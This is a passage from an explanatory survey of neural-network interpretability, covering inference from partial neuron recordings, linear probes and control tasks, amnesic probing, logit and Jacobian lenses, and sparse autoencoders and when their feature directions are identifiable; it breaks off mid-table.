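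Numerical precision is a separate problem. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the fast cryptanalytic methods typically need 64-bit arithmetic and don't apply to the larger 16-bit image networks in that study, whose layers also grow wider with depth. Network A illustrates the precision problem, since its output at (2, 0) is 1 and changing x2 by 0.0001 in either direction raises the output only to 1.0001. This bend is easy to detect in 64-bit arithmetic, but in the usual 16-bit format the next number after 1 is about 1.001, so all three outputs round to 1 and the bend disappears. A larger step would make the bend visible again but may cross several boundaries at once in a network with thousands of neurons.

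## How much can be inferred when only some neurons are recorded?

Unlike the observers in the last section, neuroscientists can usually record some of the neurons directly while the network works. Current techniques can record up to tens of thousands of neurons at once. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) note in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* that this is a tiny fraction of most circuits in the cortex, so researchers have to infer the rest.

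### Predicting outputs from part of a layer

In *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks from Many Partial Recordings*, Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019) used artificial networks in place of brains so they could check their answers. They trained two networks to classify MNIST digits, one with four hidden layers of 128 neurons and one with seven hidden layers that narrowed from 512 neurons to 128. They then recorded a random subset of one hidden layer, along with all ten output neurons, while the network processed other images. After a while they switched to a new random subset, typically using ten in all.

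Arani and colleagues aimed to predict the ten outputs from the hidden layer's activity. Wherever a neuron was missing from a recording, they filled in its average activation, then trained a small new network on the completed data. To compare subset sizes fairly, they kept the total number of recorded values about the same, using 300,000 samples for a subset of one neuron and 2,300 for a subset of 128.

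Larger subsets gave smaller errors even though the amount of data didn't grow. With roughly 20% of a layer recorded at a time (about 26 neurons in a layer of 128), the error was nearly as low as with the whole layer.

Ten random subsets of 20% together cover about 89% of a layer, so most neurons were recorded at least once. But only about a third of the possible pairs of neurons were ever recorded together, so the new network predicted the outputs well without any data on how most pairs behave together. With a single small subset, it could not meaningfully predict the outputs. Using more subsets, up to 27, largely made up for recording few neurons at once.

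These results are about copying the function from the hidden layer to the outputs, and they don't show what any hidden neuron does. Arani and colleagues also warn that digits are unusually simple data, so 20% may be too low for harder tasks. When they predicted the velocity of a monkey's hand from subsets of 172 neurons in its premotor cortex, larger subsets kept improving the prediction, with no sign of levelling off.

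### Neurons never recorded together

Suppose an experimenter records neuron 1 with neuron 2, and later neuron 2 with neuron 3, but never neuron 1 with neuron 3. Both recorded pairs have a correlation of 0.6. The missing correlation must then lie between the two values of

r12·r23 ± √((1 − r12²)(1 − r23²)),

which are −0.28 and 1. If both recorded correlations are zero, the missing one can take any value from −1 to 1. Longer recordings of the same two pairs don't narrow the range.

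The gap also affects what the experimenter can conclude about the pairs that were recorded. A common test of whether neurons 1 and 2 are directly related is their correlation after correcting for neuron 3. This corrected correlation is about 0.51 if r13 is 0.36, but only about 0.17 if r13 is 0.9, and the recordings are consistent with both. *Graph quilting* (2019) studies this problem for large populations, where the experimenter wants to map all the direct relations but lacks the covariances for some pairs. The experimenter has to add an assumption, for instance that neurons 1 and 3 are related only through neuron 2. In the simplest models, this makes r13 equal to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

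Recording all three pairs determines the three correlations but not how the three neurons behave together. Suppose each neuron is on for half of the inputs and every pair is independent. If the three neurons are fully independent, all of them are on for one input in eight. But neuron 3 could instead be on when exactly one of the other two is on, and off otherwise. Every pair is still independent, but the three are never on together. A later neuron that computes ReLU(h1 + h2 + h3 − 2) would be active on an eighth of the inputs in the first case and on none in the second.

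### Hidden common inputs

An unrecorded neuron can make two recorded neurons look connected. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each copy a hidden neuron's activation and add independent noise with the same variance as the signal. Their correlation is 0.5 even though they are not connected, and the best linear prediction of neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives neuron 1 a weight of 0.5. Collecting more data only makes the estimate of this false weight more precise. If the hidden signal reaches neuron 1 slightly earlier, neuron 1 will seem to drive neuron 2. Once the experimenter also records the hidden neuron, the best prediction of neuron 2 depends only on the hidden neuron, so neuron 1's weight falls to zero.

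In *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015) simulated 50 spiking neurons, 16 of which had no connections to one another but shared many inputs from the other 34. When they recorded only those 16, their estimate contained many false connections, even after 500 million time steps. The false connections largely disappeared when they spread the same number of observations over the whole network, recording about 16 randomly chosen neurons at a time.

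Changing the subset of neurons works because every pair is eventually recorded together. A microscope that moves steadily across the tissue would miss some pairs, because distant neurons would never be in view at the same time.

Soudry and colleagues also tried recording only 2 of 50 neurons at a time. After 5.5 simulated hours, the estimated weights had a correlation of about 0.84 with the true ones, and only 4 of the 448 connections had the wrong sign. The disadvantage is the recording time. In their simulations, the minimum time T grew roughly as

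T ∝ N/p²,

where N is the number of neurons and p is the fraction recorded at a time. The square appears because both members of a pair have to be in view. Recording a tenth of the network at a time therefore takes about 100 times as long as recording all of it. In a larger simulation of the same 5.5 hours, with 1,000 neurons available for recording and 200 that stayed hidden, they detected 99.9% of the excitatory connections of about median strength when they recorded all 1,000 neurons together. This fell to 34.9% with a fifth at a time and 16.1% with a tenth.

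Inputs from unrecorded neurons interfere less with inference when connections are rare. *Inferring and validating mechanistic models of neural microcircuits based on spike-train data* compared three methods with 20 of 1,000 simulated neurons recorded. All three performed well when each possible connection existed with probability 0.1, but the task became harder at 0.3.

Unrecorded neurons can also lead researchers to infer the wrong mechanism. If ten unrecorded neurons fire one after another and each excites the same recorded neuron, the recorded neuron is on for ten time steps and then off. A model that predicts its next activation as a fixed multiple of its current one fits best with a multiple of 0.9, as if the neuron kept itself active, although its true effect on itself is zero.

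Qian and colleagues found this kind of error in larger networks. They built a network that remembers an input by passing activity along a chain of patterns, then fitted a linear model to recordings of some of its neurons. The fitted model contained a line attractor, a line of stable states, which is a different way to store a memory. They scored the fit as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the model's longest and second-longest timescales. The score was 6.13, a ratio of about 70. A network that really had a line attractor produced a fit with a score of 6.67, so the score hardly distinguishes the two mechanisms. Earlier animal studies had treated scores of around 1 as evidence of an approximate line attractor.

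The error depends on the kind of network. For linear networks with symmetric connections, and a somewhat broader class, Qian and colleagues prove that recording only some of the neurons can't make a network appear to have long timescales that it lacks.

### Known wiring, unknown neurons

For some animals, researchers have a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. It doesn't include each neuron's properties, such as its bias or its gain, which is how steeply its response rises with its input. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many recordings could make up for the missing properties.

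The experiments used pairs of simulated recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back onto one another. The "student" had the same wiring as the "teacher" but different biases and gains. The student was adjusted until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, and then the remaining neurons were compared. Two of the teachers used real wiring from fruit flies, taken from a circuit for movement in larvae and the system that tracks head direction in adults.

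A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the unrecorded ones well above chance. The minimum number depended on the dimension of the activity (how many independent patterns it combines), not on the number of neurons in the network. The prediction failed when the student network didn't have the teacher network's wiring.

As a simplified case, suppose the activations of 1,000 neurons are all weighted sums of the same five changing signals. If we know every neuron's weights, we can calculate the five signals from recordings of five suitable neurons, then use the signals to calculate the other 995 activations. Five recordings would also be enough for 10,000 neurons that followed five signals. But if we don't know an unrecorded neuron's weights, we can't work them out from recordings of other neurons, however many we have.

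In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's networks, knowing the wiring provides much of this missing information and leaves far fewer quantities to fit. A network of 1,000 neurons can have a million connections but has only 2,000 biases and gains.

Knowledge of a circuit's task can substitute for recordings. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) describes a model that predicted neural activity from the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways and the computation the circuit performs. Wiring alone is often not enough, because the same wiring can produce many patterns of activity, according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*.

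A model can also predict hidden activity correctly without finding the rules that generate it. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) examines this for a single cell, using models trained on the current fed into a standard simulated neuron and the resulting voltage. It concludes that recovering the neuron's hidden states doesn't prove that a model has found the mechanism.

### A chip with no hidden parts

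Jonas and Kording studied a fully recorded microprocessor, so no data were missing. They removed transistors and also tried several methods that use only recordings, then compared the results with the known design.

| Analysis | What it found | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Response of single transistors to screen brightness | A few switch at rates that depend strongly on the latest pixel's brightness | The five examples shown are not directly related to that brightness |
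| Correlations among 64 transistors | Most pairs have little or no correlation | The group's joint activity is far from independent |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, but in one game the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | Each affects the other |
| Six patterns that best summarise all transistors | Some follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

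The second row is a practical example of the problem with the three neurons that looked independent in pairs. Jonas and Kording showed that a model that treats transistors as independent badly mispredicts how many switch at once.

Methods designed for brains may fail on a chip for reasons that don't matter in brains, because neurons have far more inputs than transistors and a brain does much more in parallel. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that other differences should have made the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and a clear architecture.

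A more serious limitation is that they simulated only the start of three games, so many of the chip's functions may never have affected the data. They also used a linear method to search for summary patterns, although transistors are nonlinear. They suggest that researchers could learn more by looking for components they already expect to find, such as adders.

### What carries over to artificial networks

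Anyone who has an artificial network's weights can run it and record every neuron on the same input, which also captures every pair of neurons together. They don't need to infer the wiring from activity, because the weights specify it. How many neurons to record therefore matters mainly to an outsider who receives only some of the activations.

The 20% of neurons that was enough to predict digit scores could be far too few for that outsider to recover features in superposition. Each recorded neuron supplies one row of W in the equation y = Wh, so leaving out 80% of a layer's neurons discards 80% of the measurements that sparse recovery relies on.

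Common inputs can also make neurons correlated when every neuron is recorded, although the recordings then make those inputs visible. In network A, the first neuron computes ReLU(x1) and the third computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Both tend to rise with x1, so their activations are correlated on many sets of inputs, but neither affects the other. We can tell this from the weights, but not from the activations alone.

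In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) found that even sophisticated methods tended to report connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected, and that this error can persist with unlimited data from every cell. It happens when the model used for inference differs from the network's true dynamics, which is unavoidable in a brain. We know the true dynamics of an artificial network, but the same error can return if we replace part of the network with a simpler model and infer connections from the fit. Das and Fiete suggest that suppressing some of the activity, to push the circuit far from its usual state, might reduce the bias.

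Artificial networks have counterparts to the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness. A neuron whose activation follows the brightness of an image may help compute brightness, receive the result of that computation, or respond to something else that varies with brightness. Recording every neuron isn't enough to determine which of these is true.

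## What does probing show about concepts and outputs?

A network may represent brightness across many neurons instead of in one. Researchers therefore often train a simple model, called a probe, to predict a chosen property from the activations of a whole layer. A probe can only find concepts that researchers have labeled. Sharkey and colleagues contrast probing, in which researchers start from a human concept and search the network for it, with reverse engineering, in which they start from the network's own parts.

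### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a layer represents that a text is in French. They collect texts and label each one 1 if it is in French and 0 if it isn't. They run the network on every text and store the layer's activations h, without changing the network's weights. The probe consists of a list of weights w, one per neuron, and a constant b, which together turn the activations into a probability:

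p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The investigator adjusts w and b until p is as high as possible for the French texts and as low as possible for the others, then tests the probe on texts that weren't used for fitting. For a property with several values, the probe has one list of weights per value and a softmax. The probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 90% of the texts are in French, answering "French" every time is 90% accurate.

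### Readable but unused

An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the property, but not that the outputs depend on it. Take a small network that reads reviews. Let s be 1 if the review is positive and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if it is in French and 0 if not. One layer has two neurons,

h1 = s + t and h2 = s − t + 1,

and the output is h1 + h2 = 2s + 1. The difference h1 − h2 is 1 for French reviews and −1 for the rest, so a probe with weights (1, −1) identifies the language perfectly. The output never depends on the language, because t cancels in the sum. Changing the language moves the activations along (1, −1), which lies in the null space of the output weights (1, 1).

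Knowing which neurons the probe relies on wouldn't reveal this, since the probe relies on both neurons and both affect the output. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network learned to represent the property. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights.

### Present but not linearly readable

A linear probe can also fail when the information is there. Suppose two neurons record, as 1 or 0, whether each of two words occurs, and the property is that exactly one of them does. No straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. But the property equals

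h1 + h2 − 2 ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1),

so the next layer could easily compute it. A linear readout also failed on the two features that shared one dimension, although a ReLU could recover them.

A probe with its own hidden neurons would succeed here, but it would be unclear whether the network had computed "exactly one word" or the probe had computed it from activations that only recorded the two words.

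### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The tags follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising one for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

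| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on parts of speech, but far better at memorising random tags. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better with the random rule (93.0%) than with the real grammar (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer reliably improved selectivity, but dropout, the usual way to regularise a probe, didn't.

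Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech more accurately than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but had lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is present.

This explanation also exposes a weakness in the method, because activations that identify the word contain everything needed for the control task. High control accuracy may therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by that gap, it would have been the least selective probe in the study, although other tests pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing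 with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a description of the labels can be, given the activations. This is meant to avoid the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a standard check. The control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will rescue an answer when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in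 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

The separation was even clearer in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were almost 100% accurate, while control probes stayed within 0.2 points of the 50% baseline. But the language probe in the review network was also perfect, even though the output ignores language, and no comparison with random labels would reveal that.

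### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it, uses a given property. They removed the property from the activations and checked whether the outputs changed. To remove it, they trained a linear probe for the property, projected the activations onto the null space of the probe's weights, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The repetition matters because a property can remain readable after one direction is removed. *Refit the Probe* rejects single-direction removal as a test of whether a network needs a property.

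Elazar and colleagues then passed the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
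| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but removing the phrase-boundary information did not harm the model's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property can be easy to detect with a probe and still be unimportant to the final prediction.

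The strongest evidence that BERT uses a property is for parts of speech, where removing the property did much more damage than removing random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker because BERT's layers have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, whatever those directions represent. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for the 45 part-of-speech tags but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations had removed other information too.

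In the experiments above, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. During training that word is usually hidden, and BERT's accuracy in that setting was about 57%. Removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden. It may also use them in earlier layers, before the researchers removed them.

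The review network shows how removing a probe's direction can mislead. If the investigator fits the language probe on all four kinds of review, removing its direction replaces both activations with their average. Their sum, and so the output, stays the same, which correctly shows that the output doesn't depend on language. But if the only reviews available are positive French ones, with activations (2, 1), and negative English ones, with activations (0, 1), the probe uses only the first neuron. Removing its direction leaves (0, 1) in both cases, so the output no longer distinguishes them. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the network uses language, because the probe's direction mixes sentiment with language.

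### Do probes work on new combinations?

Correlations in the training data can also make a probe fail on new inputs. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of an unusual combination that a network may need to represent. Suppose December adds (1, 0) to a layer's activations, July adds (0, 1) and Christmas adds (1, 1). The training texts mention either Christmas and December, giving (2, 1), or December and July, giving (1, 1). A probe for Christmas will learn to check whether the first activation exceeds 1.5. Christmas in July gives (1, 2), so the probe misses it. A linear probe that checked whether the two activations sum to more than 2.5 would classify all three combinations correctly, but nothing in the training texts favours it.

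In other cases, no linear probe works for every combination of features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that superposition causes this, because a boundary that is flat in the space of features may not stay flat in the smaller space of activations. They built artificial activations from known sparse features, trained probes on some combinations, and tested them on others. With up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83% accurate on new combinations. A method that first learned the feature directions and then solved a sparse recovery problem for each input reached about 92%. Sparse recovery stayed at about 97% even with 10,000 features when it was given the true directions, but it fell behind the probes as the number of features grew when it had to learn them. Its advantage over probes therefore depends on finding good directions.

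The difference nearly disappears on real models. Over eight text-classification datasets, linear probes averaged 95.62% on Gemma 2 2B and 92.21% on the smaller Pythia-70M, while the sparse method averaged 95.79% and 92.38%. These tests used texts of the same kind as the training texts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. The failure on new combinations is therefore well established for artificial data but untested for language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also discuss a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which linear probes generalised to new kinds of data better than sparse autoencoders, a rival method based on learned directions.

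Theory can't settle the question for a typical layer either. For 100 active features out of a million, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear readouts need about 20,000, and they note that a width of 4,096 lies between the two. Both figures omit constants. The larger one is for readouts that work on every combination of features, and Vompa's guarantee for a single combination needs far fewer dimensions.

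### Reading activations as words

Another kind of readout, the logit lens, uses the network's own output weights, so it needs no human labels or training. A transformer builds its last hidden vector layer by layer, as a running sum called the residual stream. The logit lens applies the final matrix, which produces the logits, to this sum at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* how researchers use it to follow a prediction from layer to layer, or to see which tokens a single neuron promotes.

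The logit lens works only if the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose the final matrix reads token A's logit from the first coordinate and token B's from the second, and the remaining layers exchange the two coordinates. If the earlier layer's activation is (3, 1), the logit lens gives A the higher logit, but the remaining layers turn the activation into (1, 3) and the network outputs B.

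The tuned lens corrects for such changes. For each layer, it first multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant, both fitted so that the resulting probabilities match the network's final ones. In the example, it would learn the exchange and favour B. But it is still a probe trained with the network's outputs as labels, so it can use anything that correlates with them, including activations that the later layers ignore.

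The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026, measures the effect of changing the activations. The Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each coordinate of the final vector changes when each coordinate of an earlier one changes slightly. The researchers average this table over 1,000 texts, and over the current and later positions in each text, to get one matrix J for each layer. They then read the activations h as

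softmax(W norm(J h)),

where W is the final matrix and norm is the final normalisation. Each row of WJ is a direction in the layer, paired with one token. To a first approximation, and before normalisation, moving the activations along any direction changes a token's logit by the product of that direction with the token's row, averaged over contexts.

Averaging is meant to isolate concepts that the model could put into words in many situations, rather than those that affect its next word in one text. It can also hide some effects, because a direction that raises a token's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half has an average slope of zero, however much the model uses it.

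The lens revealed words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, "halfway" and "done" ranked highly while the model counted to five. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which the lens showed 9 and then 7 when the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence.

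Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect the outputs. While the model read a Spanish passage, they swapped the activations' components along the directions for "Spanish" and "French" and left the rest unchanged. When asked, the model then said the passage was in French and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the country's currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. A probe could identify the passage's language by using either the directions that affected the answers or whatever kept the model writing in Spanish, and its accuracy would not show which it used.

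The lens covers only part of what a layer represents. It works mainly for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, the researchers consider only combinations of a few token directions, and they call their limit on the number somewhat arbitrary. These combinations account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. Neel Nanda's invited commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

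### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that researchers make about a feature.

| Level | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a baseline that doesn't use the activations |
| L2, accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy |
| L3, identification | The feature's direction can be recovered from the activations, apart from order, sign and scale |
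| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts the effects of interventions that nobody used to build it |

Evidence for one level isn't always evidence for the levels before it. A successful probe supports L1 or L2 but doesn't establish L3, because the weights used to read a feature can differ from the direction that stores it.

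L5 requires an intervention, such as exchanging Spanish and French. Interventions also measure how much a feature matters, which a probe's accuracy doesn't. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which probes limited to a few neurons found individual neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron (removing its contribution) raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

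The review network shows why L6 requires more. "The output is 2s + 1 and does not depend on language" is correct for every review. But if we force the first neuron to zero, the output becomes s − t + 1, which is 2 for a positive English review and 1 for a positive French one. To predict this, an account has to include that both neurons carry information about language and that the language terms normally cancel.

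## Can more features than neurons be recovered from activations?

A probe needs labels for a chosen property, and the Jacobian lens works mainly for concepts that have a token, so both can miss a feature nobody thought to look for. Suppose an investigator records all d neurons of a layer on millions of inputs. They assume only that each list of activations has the form y = Wh, where the columns of W are the m feature directions and h is sparse. Basis pursuit requires a known W, but here the investigator must learn both W and h from the recordings.

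### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning looks for a matrix D, the dictionary, and a sparse list z for each recording, such that Dz is close to y. Klindt and colleagues describe the classical method, which alternates between two steps. The first holds D fixed and finds, for each recording, the z that minimises

‖y − Dz‖² + λ(|z1| + … + |zM|).

The second holds every z fixed and adjusts D to reduce the squared error. The investigator chooses M, the number of columns in D, and λ sets how strongly the method favours sparse lists over accurate ones. Each column of D must have length 1, because otherwise doubling D and halving every z would halve the penalty without changing Dz.

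The first step solves a separate optimisation problem for every recording, which is slow. A sparse autoencoder replaces it with one layer of neurons, trained together with the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Ey + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

Each row of the encoder E holds the weights with which one unit reads the activations. The bias b sets how large that reading must be before the unit becomes active. The decoder D turns the active units back into activations, c is a constant added to every reconstruction, and ŷ is the result. Training minimises the average of

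‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z1 + … + zM).

The penalty makes the values too small. If a single feature has the value t and the dictionary contains its exact direction, the loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = t − λ/2. Several newer designs therefore control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero.

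The encoder is also weaker than basis pursuit because each unit computes one fixed weighted sum, like the fixed readouts that needed a width of order k² log m. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that sparse autoencoders can't match the best recovery compressed sensing allows, and they report that encoders with more layers recover the values better.

### Rebuilding the activations is not enough

A low loss means that ŷ is close to y, but the directions in D and the values in z may still differ from the true ones.

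Suppose a layer has two neurons. A text that mentions a river adds (1, 0) to its activations, and a text that mentions the Nile adds (0, 1). The Nile is a river, so a text about it gives (1, 1), while a text about the Danube gives (1, 0). Two dictionaries rebuild both texts exactly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Values for the Danube | Values for the Nile |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
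| (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 |

The first dictionary is the true one, but the second has a lower loss. On the Nile text, the second uses one unit instead of two, and its penalty is about 1.41λ instead of 2λ. More recordings of the same kind would not change this.

An autoencoder can also return the wrong values when it has learned the right directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and whose true values are 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The activations are (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder that has learned these exact directions returns the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These values reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

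Correct values are stronger evidence. If the values are correct on enough varied inputs and the reconstruction is exact, the recordings together give linear equations that only one set of directions satisfies.

### When the directions are identifiable

Klindt and colleagues base their proposal for recovering a network's features on a theorem about classifiers. If a classifier reaches the lowest possible loss on data generated in a particular clustered way, its activations are a linear function of the variables that generated the data. Sparse coding can then separate those variables. As evidence for linearity, they added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. A test on ten further examples was statistically significant for activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not for raw pixels (p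 ≈ 0.88).

The theorem's assumptions don't yet match the setting where sparse coding is used. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes as many variables as neurons, whereas sparse coding is of interest because there may be more. The theorem also assumes that the variables lie on a sphere and that most of them are nonzero, while sparse coding assumes that most are zero.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, start from y = Wh and prove that the recordings can determine the directions even when features outnumber neurons. They assume that:

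- each recording contains at most a fixed number of features, with non-negative values;
- a feature has a substantial value, on average, when it is present;
- among the recordings that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√m;
- any two directions are nearly perpendicular.

Some dictionary then explains the data, and every other dictionary that satisfies the same conditions matches it up to order, scale and splitting, with an error that vanishes as m grows. Splitting means that one dictionary may contain several directions where the other has one direction equal to their weighted sum. The theorem doesn't require the investigator to know m.

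The condition on shared recordings is strict, since 1/√m is one in a thousand for a million features. The river example fails it completely, because every text that mentions the Nile also mentions a river. General and specific concepts often occur together in this way, so the condition excludes many features that people want to find.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, after a fixed number of steps, a simplified training algorithm gives every feature a unit whose direction nearly matches its own. The proof assumes that the feature directions are random, the features occur about equally often, and each unit has a fixed negative bias. It also treats the units as if they learned independently, which makes the required width very large. With three equally strong features per recording and units active on 1% of recordings, the proof requires roughly a million units per feature. Simulations needed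 only a few per feature, because a unit that has learned a feature removes it from the error, which leaves the other units to learn something else.

In one simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the share of common recordings approached 1/√256, or 1/16. In another, the basic algorithm missed many more of the rarer features once they occurred less than 30% as often as the common ones.

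### How strict the sparsity condition can be

Cui and colleagues guarantee full recovery of the feature values only in the limit where features are almost never active. Their autoencoder has no biases or penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. They also require that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. In that limit, the true directions minimise the loss, and almost every input with any active features has exactly one active feature.

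Even if each feature is rare, many can be active at once. With a million independent features, each active on one input in 100,000, an average input has ten active features, and only about 0.05% of inputs have fewer than two. For 99% of inputs to have at most one active feature, the average would have to be about 0.15, so most inputs would have no active features.

The failures in their counterexamples are partly due to the data rather than the autoencoder. In the example above, the values 0.5, 1 and 0.8 give the same activations as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so no decoder could distinguish them. A second example uses three directions at 120 degrees and the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Basis pursuit restricted to non-negative values would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which differ from the original values but give the same activations. The autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, which give different activations. Chen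 and colleagues can allow several active features because their assumptions exclude directions that overlap this strongly.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an autoencoder has more units than there are features, many settings of its weights bring an approximate loss to zero, and some of them contain none of the true directions. This loss counts only the error in rebuilding each feature when that feature occurs alone. The approximation is close only when inputs rarely contain more than one feature, so the theorem covers much the same extreme case as Cui and colleagues' guarantee. The results differ because Tang and colleagues allow more units than features, and separate weights for reading and rebuilding activations.

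Training can also get stuck before the error reaches zero. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two units. The first unit responds equally to both features and rebuilds each as (½, ½). The second never activates, so it receives no training signal. Small changes to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone can't reduce the error, although using the second unit would make perfect reconstruction possible. Researchers often reset units that never activate, called dead units, during training, and in a test on Llama 3.1 8B this lowered the final loss.

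### Tests with known features

Researchers can use artificial data to compare learned directions with the true ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) mixed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder the same number of units and the correct average number of active features. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 directions in 768 dimensions and 16,000 autoencoder units.

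| | Tang and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies |
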